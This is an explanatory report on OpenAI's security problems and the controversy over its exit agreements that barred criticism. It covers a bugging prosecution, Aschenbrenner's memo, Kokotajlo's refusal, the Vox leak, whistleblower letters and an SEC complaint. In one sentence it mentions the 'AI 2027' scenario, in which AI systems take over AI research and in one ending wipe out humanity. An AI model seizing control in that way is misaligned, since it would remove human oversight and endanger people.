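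According to National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*, investigators estimated in the original complaint that someone had planted the recording device about two days before staff found it. In a later filing, on November 23, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September. Many involved discussions of "what may be trade secrets", according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei* reported that prosecutors put the total at more than 160 hours and said at least one recording was of a meeting with a foreign government. If prosecutors are right, the recording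 went on for weeks before OpenAI noticed.

They also said he had been in frequent contact with people connected to the Saudi government, including the communications minister, and had used an internal AI tool to look up OpenAI's meetings with Saudi officials. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to that government and describe him as an overly curious tinkerer.

Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) pointed out that Alfozan's October 27 indictment is for interception, not trade-secret theft or economic espionage. At a November hearing, the judge questioned whether he should stay in custody unless the government produced evidence for a more serious charge. He was later released on a $1 million bond. In December, prosecutors asked the judge to revoke the bond because they considered him a flight risk, while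 his lawyer said he was complying with every condition, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

If the allegations are true, they support Aschenbrenner's general point that someone could obtain OpenAI's secrets without sophisticated methods. The internal AI tool matters more than the recorder because it suggests that an employee could easily look up information unrelated to his job. But the case has nothing to do with China, and prosecutors have not publicly established that anyone passed information to a foreign government. OpenAI says it has no indication that Alfozan improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan*.

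There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen OpenAI's model weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because OpenAI kept the 2023 break-in from the public for over a year, and a competent spy would try to leave no trace.

A theft in 2023 also might not have done much harm. The Times found little evidence that the AI of the day was a significant national security risk, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that someone else owning her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful. Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about later, more capable systems. It was reasonable to warn about them in 2023, because a company needs time to change how thousands of people store and share their work.

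Aschenbrenner's warning about weak security was therefore justified at the time, and later evidence has largely supported it. His fear that China would exploit the weakness was also reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that China did so at OpenAI.

### Did OpenAI listen?

OpenAI tightened its security after Aschenbrenner left. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, had joined the board by July 2024. Dane Stuckey, previously head of security at the data company Palantir, became chief information security officer that October.

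By July 2025, OpenAI required fingerprint scans for some rooms and kept parts of its infrastructure physically cut off from outside networks, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). It also had a "deny-by-default" rule that, as Design & Reuse described it, blocked systems from the internet unless someone specifically approved the connection. The purpose was to keep the model weights from leaking.

The reports give other reasons for these measures. A person close to OpenAI's security team said that a dispute with the Chinese company DeepSeek had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, a summary of a Financial Times article. OpenAI claimed that DeepSeek had copied its models by *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another. DeepSeek did not comment. The dispute involved a Chinese rival, but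 distillation doesn't require a break-in, so the alleged copying was not the theft Aschenbrenner had described.

DeepSeek can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had already restricted access to the code and data for its o1 model, and even restricted conversations about it, in 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Aschenbrenner's memo may have helped, since he says the directors pressed management about security after reading it. But he heard that second-hand, and Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

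The limits on what teams can share with each other make it harder for a spy to learn what OpenAI is building, but they also leave fewer employees able to notice a problem on another team and tell a director about it.

If the Reuters sources are right, the improvements were not enough. One source said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. On November 3, after Reuters had asked for comment, the company announced another "security sprint" and raised its top reward to $172,000 for outsiders who report flaws. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026) reproduced the announcement, in which OpenAI said it would work with Cathedral Systems, which had just claimed to have hacked Anthropic.

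### The essay and the fund

Aschenbrenner had far more visible influence outside OpenAI. In June 2024, he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay in which he argued that AI was on course to match and then surpass human intelligence within years, and that the United States must not fall behind China. Ivanka Trump praised it on social media, and Goldman reports that investors, policymakers and national security officials passed it around.

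The essay's influence came more from explaining how insiders thought than from revealing secrets. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had packaged well what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs." The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who overlapped with him at OpenAI, expected a general or national security official to read it and conclude that something had to be done.

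Aaronson later told Goldman he worried that people who want to speed up AI at all costs would use the essay, even if Aschenbrenner disagreed with them. Some AI safety researchers also felt that he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch, and that talk of a race with China could help start one. His demand for better security is easier to defend than the race narrative, because a company that protects its model weights gives rivals less to copy and can more easily slow down.

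By October 2026, the Justice Department was presenting the Alfozan prosecution as support for a presidential memorandum on safeguarding American advances in superintelligence. The US government had come to share one of Aschenbrenner's main concerns, though it would probably have done so without him because of DeepSeek's success and the AI incidents of 2026.

He launched an investment fund, Situational Awareness LP, when he published the essay. Its early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund invests in companies likely to profit from AI, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. It gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by October of that year.

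Aschenbrenner told Patel that he wanted to make money, but also to be free to speak publicly and advise important people. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, called the fund a "theory of change", meaning that Aschenbrenner would be more credible if he put his own money behind his predictions. The fund appeared only two months after his firing, and some former colleagues speculated that he had been preparing it while still at OpenAI.

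The fund gives more reason to doubt Aschenbrenner's account of the firing than to doubt the memo. He gave that account on a podcast tied to the fund's launch, when it helped him to appear to have been fired for his foresight. In 2023, as far as anyone has shown, he had no fund to promote, and complaining to the board put his job at risk.

He also turned down equity worth close to $1 million because OpenAI wanted him to sign an agreement in return. "Freedom is priceless," he told Patel. The refusal is a point in his favour, but with rich backers he could afford it more easily than most departing employees. The 2026 evidence on OpenAI's security came from other people, so it does not depend on his motives.

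## What were OpenAI's exit terms, and what did Daniel Kokotajlo refuse?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its standard exit agreement, which would have obliged him never to criticise the company. Aschenbrenner, who left the same month, also turned down an agreement with a lot of equity attached.

Piper (2024) brought the agreement to public attention on May 17 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Five days later she published a second report for Vox, this time with the contracts. Under their terms, OpenAI could make people choose between speaking freely and keeping equity they had already earned.

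### Vested, but not safe

OpenAI's power over vested equity came from its founding documents. Staff held their profit participation units through a management company, which held a stake in Aestas, LLC. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) set the rules for both.

The vesting schedule was ordinary, with a quarter vesting on the first anniversary and the rest in equal monthly instalments over the next three years.

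Section 7.5(c) was unusual. It gave anyone who left 60 days to sign a *general release of claims*, a promise not to sue over anything that had happened up to their departure. If they didn't sign, all their units, including vested ones, fell to zero as of the day they left.

A release of claims prevents someone from suing but doesn't by itself prevent them from criticizing the company. But the agreement also required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which OpenAI read as permission to add a promise not to criticize it.

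Three other sections gave the company more ways to put pressure on former staff:

- It could wipe out the units of someone it removed for misconduct, or because it decided in good faith that their continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests. Vox described this power as covering anyone the company fired, which is broader than the text, but a persistent critic might still have worried about it.
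- It could buy out a former employee at any time for cash at fair market value. This was much milder, though it would end the person's share in any later growth.
- It could decide who took part in each tender offer, how much they could sell and at what price. Nobody had a right to an invitation.

### The agreement itself

When someone resigned, OpenAI sent a letter repeating the 60-day rule and a contract titled "General Release". The version that OpenAI (2024) used that year contained these main terms:

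| Clause | What the signer accepted | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeping their vested units was all they got in return | None |
| 5 and 6 | They gave up legal claims against OpenAI, including claims of retaliation | They could still report to government agencies, but not collect money as a result |
| 10 | They would keep the terms secret "now and forever" | They could tell their lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family |
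| 11 | If they broke the agreement, OpenAI could take back the equity and recover damages and legal fees | OpenAI had to prove the breach |
| 14 | They would not disparage OpenAI or its officers, directors and equity holders, among others | They could exercise rights that no contract can remove, and obey court orders |
| 20 | A private arbitrator in San Francisco would decide disputes, not a judge or jury | Either side could ask a court for an injunction |
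| 24 | The offer lapsed unless they signed within seven days | None |

Clause 14 has no end date, which is why Piper called it a lifelong ban. It covers statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a signer might have argued that a measured safety warning was meant to inform people rather than harm the company. But the clause lists disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, so a true statement could still have breached it.

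Piper wrote in her first report, which Willison excerpted, that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. The published wording is slightly narrower, because clause 10 makes the terms confidential but not the agreement's existence. The difference was small in practice, since a former employee who said "I'm not allowed to criticise OpenAI" would be revealing one of the terms.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, signed such an agreement about a year before he said so publicly. In a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced, he wrote that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity".

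### What one engineer stood to lose

Suppose an engineer received a single grant of units worth $2 million and left after two and a half years. A quarter of the grant vested on her first anniversary, and half of the rest vested over the next year and a half. So 62.5% of the grant, or $1.25 million, had vested when she left. She lost the other $750,000 whatever she did.

If she signs within the week, she keeps her $1.25 million in equity, but she can't sell it until OpenAI invites her to. By signing, she also agrees never to disparage the company, so she could lose the whole sum over any later interview.

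If she *refuses*, she can criticise OpenAI and still sue it, but she loses her $1.25 million after 60 days. She can't reveal secrets, because the confidentiality agreement she signed on joining still applies.

If she delays, the offer lapses after seven days, but the 60-day deadline still applies. She then depends on OpenAI to send a new agreement or accept one her lawyer has written.

Vox reported that OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time. One employee who asked for another week to review the papers was told they had to sign within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". The founding agreement allowed 60 days, so OpenAI had added the one-week deadline itself.

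Most people gave in, according to Vox, but one former employee rejected the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him papers with a different threat. If he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other chance to sell equity that the company arranged.

The engineer would then keep her $1.25 million in units but might not be able to sell them for many years, and OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. When Vox asked about the tactic, a spokesperson said former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That reply covers people who join competitors, but it doesn't address people who refuse to sign.

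### Why Kokotajlo left

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, where his job included forecasting AI progress. In an earlier job he had thought AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he believed there was a 50% chance it would arrive by 2027 and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. Many of his colleagues presumably disagreed, but his estimates gave him good reason to care whether OpenAI was careful.

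Kokotajlo thought OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. His main example was a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India in 2022. He said he had been told that Microsoft ran it without approval from the deployment safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that some staff believed the new Bing contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft's spokesman disputed this and said the tests had used no OpenAI model. Because Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, his account helps explain why he lost trust but doesn't prove there was a breach.

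In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and put more time and resources into guarding against AI's risks. He says Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. When he resigned, Kokotajlo wrote to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Times that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

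### What he gave up, or thought he had

Kokotajlo explained his refusal on the forum LessWrong, in a thread started by the user simeon_c, who wanted to raise money to cover some of Kokotajlo's loss. "Basically I wanted to retain my ability to criticize the company in the future," he wrote. He wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, and the thought of media attention scared him a little.

Kokotajlo put the equity at about 85% of his family's net worth and told the Times it was worth roughly $1.7 million. If both figures are right, his family had about $300,000 apart from the equity. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the stake as approximately $2 million. Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value the equity, so the gap between the two estimates means little.

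Refusing did not free Kokotajlo to disclose everything he knew. He wrote in the thread that he was still under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI and had only declined to take on new ones.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his equity in the end. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), OpenAI told former employees on May 23 that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", which covers people who had refused to sign.

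The dates also suggest that OpenAI backed down before his 60 days ran out. *OpenAI Exodus*, a round-up of the departures, says he had quit by April 18. If he left between April 1 and April 18, the 60 days ended between May 31 and June 17. It is unclear whether he has since sold any units.

Kokotajlo's refusal was still brave, because in April he had a written warning that he would lose the money and no reason to expect OpenAI to change its mind within weeks.

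### Who gave Vox the contracts?

Kokotajlo refused the terms, but nobody has shown that he was one of the people who leaked the documents. The Decoder reported that a colleague praised him for refusing the terms and making them known to Vox, and he did speak on the record to Piper, the Vox reporter, about why he had left. Piper, however, credits the documents to unnamed former employees.

Any source who had signed the General Release had agreed to keep its terms secret forever, so giving it to a reporter broke that agreement and put their equity at risk. A source who had never signed was not bound by that clause, although the confidentiality agreement from their first day at OpenAI might still have covered the documents. Vox did not say which sources had signed, and doing so would have made them easier to identify.

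### What did Altman and Kwon know?

Altman replied the day after Piper's first report, posting that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He admitted that earlier exit documents contained a provision about cancelling equity and said he was embarrassed by it: "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Piper's second report contrasted that statement with Altman's signatures on the Aestas agreement, which contains the 60-day rule. All three signatures on the agreement are his. He signed once for OpenAI GP, the company that managed Aestas, and twice for OpenAI GP acting on the members' behalf under a power of attorney. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without his knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

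Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggest Altman did know. They show that he signed the rule thirteen months before he claimed ignorance, which makes the claim awkward but still possible. Chief executives sign long contracts that lawyers have drafted, and this clause is on page 51. It mentions only a release of claims, so he would not have learned from it that his staff were adding a lifelong promise of silence or giving people a week to accept it.

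Jason Kwon's position is harder to defend. Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago". He took the blame for how long it had lasted. But his name, with the title of general counsel, is on the letter telling leavers they had to sign a release to keep their vested units. The letter is short and clear. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the release itself for OpenAI.

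Some people at OpenAI clearly understood what the terms did, because they were using them that spring to press departing employees to sign. When the former employee's lawyer challenged the threat to cancel his units, somebody used the tender offer as leverage instead. Vox could not establish who authorised this.

Kwon told Vox that OpenAI was sorry for the distress it had caused "great people who have worked hard for us" and was working to fix the problem.

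### Would the terms have held up?

No court seems to have ruled on the agreement, and most public legal opinions about it come from people who have a stake in it or only a partial view of it.

The first argument against enforcing the exit terms is that a contract requires an exchange, and OpenAI was offering people only equity they had already earned. OpenAI could obviously reply that the equity had always been conditional, because the founding agreement required a release.

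A commenter on *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* replied that new hires had agreed to sign a general release one day, a term people do not normally understand to include a lifelong ban on criticism. The commenter argued that a company shouldn't be able to use a familiar term to impose new obligations. However, the commenter had not seen the contracts, and the phrase about a release "acceptable to the Company" gives OpenAI a better argument than the commenter recognized.

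That phrase also weakens a suggestion in *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, whose author is not a lawyer. It proposed that departing employees could have their own lawyers write a plain release of claims, send it in within 60 days, and keep their equity while staying free to speak. OpenAI could have called the substitute unacceptable, and a judge or arbitrator would then have had to decide whether it could reject an otherwise adequate release just to obtain a promise of silence. The employee would have had a decent case, but not many people would willingly risk $1.25 million on it.

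In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one person who signed the agreement reported legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially if OpenAI tried to punish a true and reasonable statement. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", which is strong criticism but not quite a claim that the threat was unlawful.

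Exclusion from tender offers would probably have been harder to fight, because the founding agreement expressly let OpenAI choose who could sell and guaranteed no one the chance to.

The terms could keep people quiet even if they were legally weak. Suppose the engineer signs, and her lawyer later gives her an 80% chance of winning if OpenAI objects to something she wants to publish. She would still have a 20% chance of losing $1.25 million, and few people would accept an expected loss of $250,000, before legal fees, to publish an opinion about a former employer.

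### Were the refusal and the leak justified?

Kokotajlo's refusal is easy to justify, since he disclosed nothing and mostly risked his own money. He had also raised his worries with Altman before he left.

One commenter on the LessWrong thread asked whether Kokotajlo could have helped the world more by signing and giving the money away. He said he didn't know whether the sacrifice had been worth it. Another commenter answered that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should probably not hold a leading position in AI safety, especially in policy. That goes too far if it includes everyone who felt unable to give up most of their savings, but the commenter has a point, because an adviser who may praise a company but not criticise it isn't much use to a legislator.

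There is also a good case for the leak. The matter was serious because the agreement skewed what outsiders heard about OpenAI, and the sources handed over the contracts themselves, which were very strong evidence.

The sources' use of internal channels is harder to judge because nobody knows what each of them had tried. At least one departing employee had challenged the terms through a lawyer, and OpenAI had responded with a new threat. Altman said his team had already been fixing the exit paperwork for about a month. If so, a private complaint might have worked a little later. But the sources could not have known that, and OpenAI had been telling people that spring to sign within a week.

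The leak also did little unintended harm. Vox reviewed hundreds of pages and published only the key documents. The copies of the letter and the release omit the employees' names and contain no model weights or dangerous research. Employees and anyone considering a job at OpenAI needed to understand its equity rules, even if the company might have preferred to keep them private.

The sources could also reasonably expect publication to help. OpenAI had written the terms and could drop them at any time, and it depended on hiring people who expected to keep the equity they had earned.

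## What did the exposure of the exit terms change?

OpenAI gave up its lifelong ban on criticism six days after the public learned of it. Piper's first report appeared on Friday, May 17, 2024. The next day Altman posted his apology and offered to fix the agreement of any worried former employee who contacted him. On Wednesday Piper published the contracts, and OpenAI told her it would contact former employees itself. It sent the messages on Thursday, May 23.

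In the memo, which CNBC saw, OpenAI promised to leave recipients' vested units alone and said it would not enforce any other non-disparagement or non-solicitation terms they had signed. (A non-solicitation term typically bars someone from luring away a former employer's staff or customers.) OpenAI also dropped non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said.

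### Who was released?

OpenAI confirmed to Bloomberg that it was releasing most former employees from their non-disparagement promises, except where the promise was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person. Piper later wrote that the people with mutual agreements included Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders.

The exception is defensible, since both sides may have wanted such a deal, but it left out some of the people who had worked most closely with Altman. Fortune (2025) repeated Karen Hao's account that Dario and Daniela Amodei had described his tactics to those around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", and outsiders heard this second-hand, years later.

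The wording of the messages also varied. OpenAI told some former employees that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release because OpenAI could later change its mind. It explicitly released others from the two promises but not from the rest of the contract. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI-testing organisation METR, pointed out that her agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, and OpenAI had sent her an informal email.

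In practice OpenAI would have struggled to sue anyone after announcing the release to the press. On August 1, Altman went further and posted that the company had "voided" the terms in May.

Jeremy Schlatter had worked at OpenAI in 2017. The message he received freed him to criticise the company, but he read it as still barring him from revealing that the agreement had existed, so he couldn't tell anyone he was free. He wrote to human resources for permission and got it.

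*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* raised the concern that OpenAI had quietly skipped its likeliest critics, because few people had publicly confirmed their release. Piper's evidence suggests otherwise. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release all told her afterwards that they had been freed, and she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and been left out, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who signed earlier sometimes had to ask to be released. Most of those who stayed silent probably didn't want to be part of a public row or had nothing to complain about.

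### Could they sell their shares?

OpenAI could still decide who took part in a tender offer. In late May, a former employee wrote to ask whether the company would ever exclude people, according to CNBC (2024). OpenAI told CNBC on June 10 that it had always offered eligible former employees the same price, whatever they had signed on leaving, and that it didn't expect this to change.

Former staff got the same price as current staff but could not always sell as much. In at least two earlier offers, former staff could sell only $2 million in shares, while current staff could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI changed the rules later that month, in a document described in CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024).

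| OpenAI's hold over former staff | Before May 2024 | After June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | Threatened if they didn't sign | OpenAI promised not to |
| Forced sale at fair market value | Allowed at any time | OpenAI promised not to enforce it and to revise the documents |
| Limit on sales | Lower than for current staff in at least two offers | The same for both |
| Timing of sales | Typically months after current staff | Both groups in the same annual offers |
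| Working for a competitor | Could mean exclusion | No longer a reason for exclusion |
| Too many sellers | OpenAI decided who sold | Current staff go first |
| Rounds for donating equity to charity | Former staff could be left out | Not addressed |

The change in the sixth row made a difference almost at once. In the SoftBank sale of December 2024, former employees were guaranteed the chance to sell as much as the old limits had allowed. For those with enough shares, that meant at least $2 million, which had previously been the maximum. Goldman noted that the Amodeis and Jack Clark, who had left to found Anthropic, seemed to meet the conditions for taking part. Under the old rules, their new jobs could have excluded them.

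The change has lasted. In 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

### What did people say once they were free?

Former staff did not reveal many hidden scandals. An employee who resigned in early June wrote on OpenAI's internal Slack that his trust in its leaders had been "completely broken", CNBC reported. Kokotajlo said that he had joined hoping OpenAI would invest much more in safety as its systems improved, and that it never did.

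Once OpenAI released them from their non-disparagement terms, former employees mostly offered judgments about whether the company could be trusted. They could say little more because they still had to keep the company's secrets. A former researcher could call OpenAI careless, but often could not give the example that had convinced her.

Barnes thought the non-disparagement clause had never been the main obstacle. She had signed the agreement, sold her equity in 2023, and did not recall fear of losing money ever affecting what she said. In her experience three other things discouraged criticism more:

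- confidentiality agreements, which covered anything a person had seen inside
- the informal power of AI companies, which could stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for their friends
- researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts

She is only one signer, and by then she had unusually little to lose. The clause must have mattered more to somebody whose savings were all in OpenAI units. But her list explains why lifting the clause led to a modest rise in candour.

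Kokotajlo made the most visible use of his freedom in April 2025, when he and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, wipe out humanity. It relied on forecasting and contained no OpenAI secrets. Vice President JD Vance said in May that he had read it.

### "A Right to Warn"

On June 4, 2024, twelve days after the release, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and ten others published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Neel Nanda, who was then at Google DeepMind and had previously worked at Anthropic, and Ramana Kumar, who had left DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

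All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, as were two who had left. Despite OpenAI's promises about equity, its staff evidently did not believe they could safely criticise it under their own names.

The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little duty to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worried the signers was legal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

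1. no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested equity
2. a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
3. a culture in which staff can raise such concerns openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
4. no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

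OpenAI had already done much of what the signers asked for in their first principle. It had also announced an anonymous hotline in March, but this fell well short of the second principle. The company ran the hotline for its own use, while the signers wanted a way to raise concerns with people the company does not pay.

The fourth principle was the contentious one. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protections had to exist in some form but called this version "obviously crazy". He thought it would let safety staff publish secrets, some of them dangerous, whenever they judged it right. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with that prediction. She said her colleagues brought her into launch discussions, knowing she might delay the launch, because they trusted her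 to be reasonable.

Achiam overstated what the signers had asked for. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should use a proper anonymous process first once one existed. But they also wrote that until then staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public". At a company without such a process, that would let an employee go public with secrets as a first step, on their own judgment, which is where the unilateralist's curse is worst. The clause makes more sense as a bargaining position, because it gives a company a strong reason to set up the process.

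OpenAI agreed in its reply that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said it would keep engaging with governments and civil society. It did not adopt the four principles. Google declined to comment.

Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either of his employers and had signed because any company trying to build AGI should have to earn public trust. That is consistent with the signers' request for a procedure. As an example of why they wanted one, Hilton wrote that the teams applying OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might have little recourse if the company gave them too little time to do the work properly.

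### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. In the summer of 2024, a LessWrong user claimed that the company had offered at least one employee a lot of money to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, answered on the forum in July. He wrote that Anthropic had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had come to see that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing them from its standard agreements since June 1. He said that anyone who had signed such terms could say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. He also said the company had never tied them to vested equity.

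Nanda then confirmed that his own non-disparagement agreement with Anthropic had explicitly forbidden him to discuss its existence, and that the company had since released him. The agreement had therefore bound him while he was publicly advocating the right to criticise any AI company, or until shortly before.

OpenAI's exit terms differed from ordinary severance deals because the company threatened to take back equity that people had already earned. Severance is usually extra money, so someone who turns it down is no worse off than before. The effect on outsiders was similar, since both kinds of deal reduced the criticism they heard.

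Anthropic began revising its terms two weeks after the first Vox report and about a month before the post about them. The timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment prompted the revision, though McCandlish did not say so. If it did, the leak of OpenAI's contracts also freed people at Anthropic, even though nobody had leaked Anthropic's contracts.

### The complaint to the SEC

On July 13, 2024, The Washington Post (2024) reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The newspaper had obtained a seven-page letter, dated July 1, in which the whistleblowers' lawyers urged SEC chairman Gary Gensler to open an investigation.

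The lawyers relied on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC's staff about a possible violation of securities law. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements did this in four ways:

- non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC
- staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- staff had to keep the agreements themselves secret
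- staff had to give up any reward for reporting

The last item matters because rewards are central to how the SEC gets information, and someone who risks a career to report an employer may need the money. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) explains that a whistleblower whose tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected.

The 2024 exit agreement that Vox published supports this allegation better than the first one, because it allowed signers to report to government agencies but not to collect a reward for doing so. The whistleblowers attached other agreements to their complaint, and earlier versions may have been stricter.

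OpenAI answered that it had already changed its exit process, according to Press Herald (2024). That change would not necessarily have protected it from a penalty. In the first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording. It also did not matter that OpenAI was privately held. In 2023 the SEC fined a private energy company, Monolith Resources, for making departing employees waive their whistleblower rewards.

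The complaint also led Charles Grassley, a Republican senator with a long record on whistleblowing, to write to Altman. Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements, every request staff had made since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and a list of any SEC investigations of OpenAI, all by August 15.

More than two years later, there is no public sign that the SEC has penalised OpenAI over the agreements or cleared it. The agency often keeps investigations confidential, so it may have found nothing worth pursuing or never looked. Debevoise reported in March 2026 that the SEC had de-emphasised cases under the rule, but in May 2026 the agency fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The allegations against OpenAI resemble conduct that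 the SEC has punished elsewhere, but nobody has tested them.

### The former employees' brief

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. On April 11, 2025, 12 former employees asked the court in Musk's lawsuit for permission to file a brief opposing the plan. They included Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright, who had all signed "A Right to Warn". Their lawyer was Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had represented that letter's OpenAI signers without charge.

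They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to OpenAI's mission, and that the company's leaders had repeatedly told staff so and used the structure to recruit them. Musk, who left the board in 2018, could not easily have supplied this evidence himself. One of the 12, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, also accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the exit terms.

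OpenAI replied that it would keep the nonprofit and was adopting the same corporate form as Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. The comparison was a fair point about those employees' interests, but it did not answer the objection about control.

On May 5 OpenAI reversed itself and announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. The restructuring it completed on October 28 kept that promise, at least formally.

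Most of the credit belongs to the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based. They supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the plan, while the former employees could only offer a judge their views. Both offices were asking questions by the end of 2024, months before the brief. When OpenAI announced its change of mind, it cited discussions with the two offices and with civic leaders. The attorneys general also won specific conditions, including a requirement that the company's directors consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security.

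The former employees probably made the outcome a little more likely. They put on record what OpenAI had told its staff, and some of them also signed an open letter to the two attorneys general in late April. But Musk's lawsuit and a coalition of California charities were pressing for the same outcome, and OpenAI seems very unlikely to have gone ahead over the objections of two attorneys general, even if the 12 had stayed quiet.

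The exit terms contributed even less directly. Kokotajlo had never signed the agreement and could have joined the brief anyway, but Hilton had signed it, so being released from it removed a risk to his savings.

### Why did it work so fast?

OpenAI changed its exit terms within a week of their exposure. By comparison, the SEC complaint has produced no known result in two years, and the fight over the nonprofit took most of a year and involved two state governments. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the change and note that the law offered Kokotajlo little protection, but bad coverage often changes nothing.

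It helped that OpenAI gave up little by making the change. If it had really never cancelled vested units, promising not to do so meant losing a threat but no money. Slowing down a product launch or giving safety research more computing power would have meant giving something up every day.

The documents also helped. Altman had responded to the first report by apologizing and claiming he hadn't known about the terms, and he might have done nothing more. Once the contracts were public, with executives' names on them, OpenAI could dispute little and could not call them one disgruntled person's interpretation.

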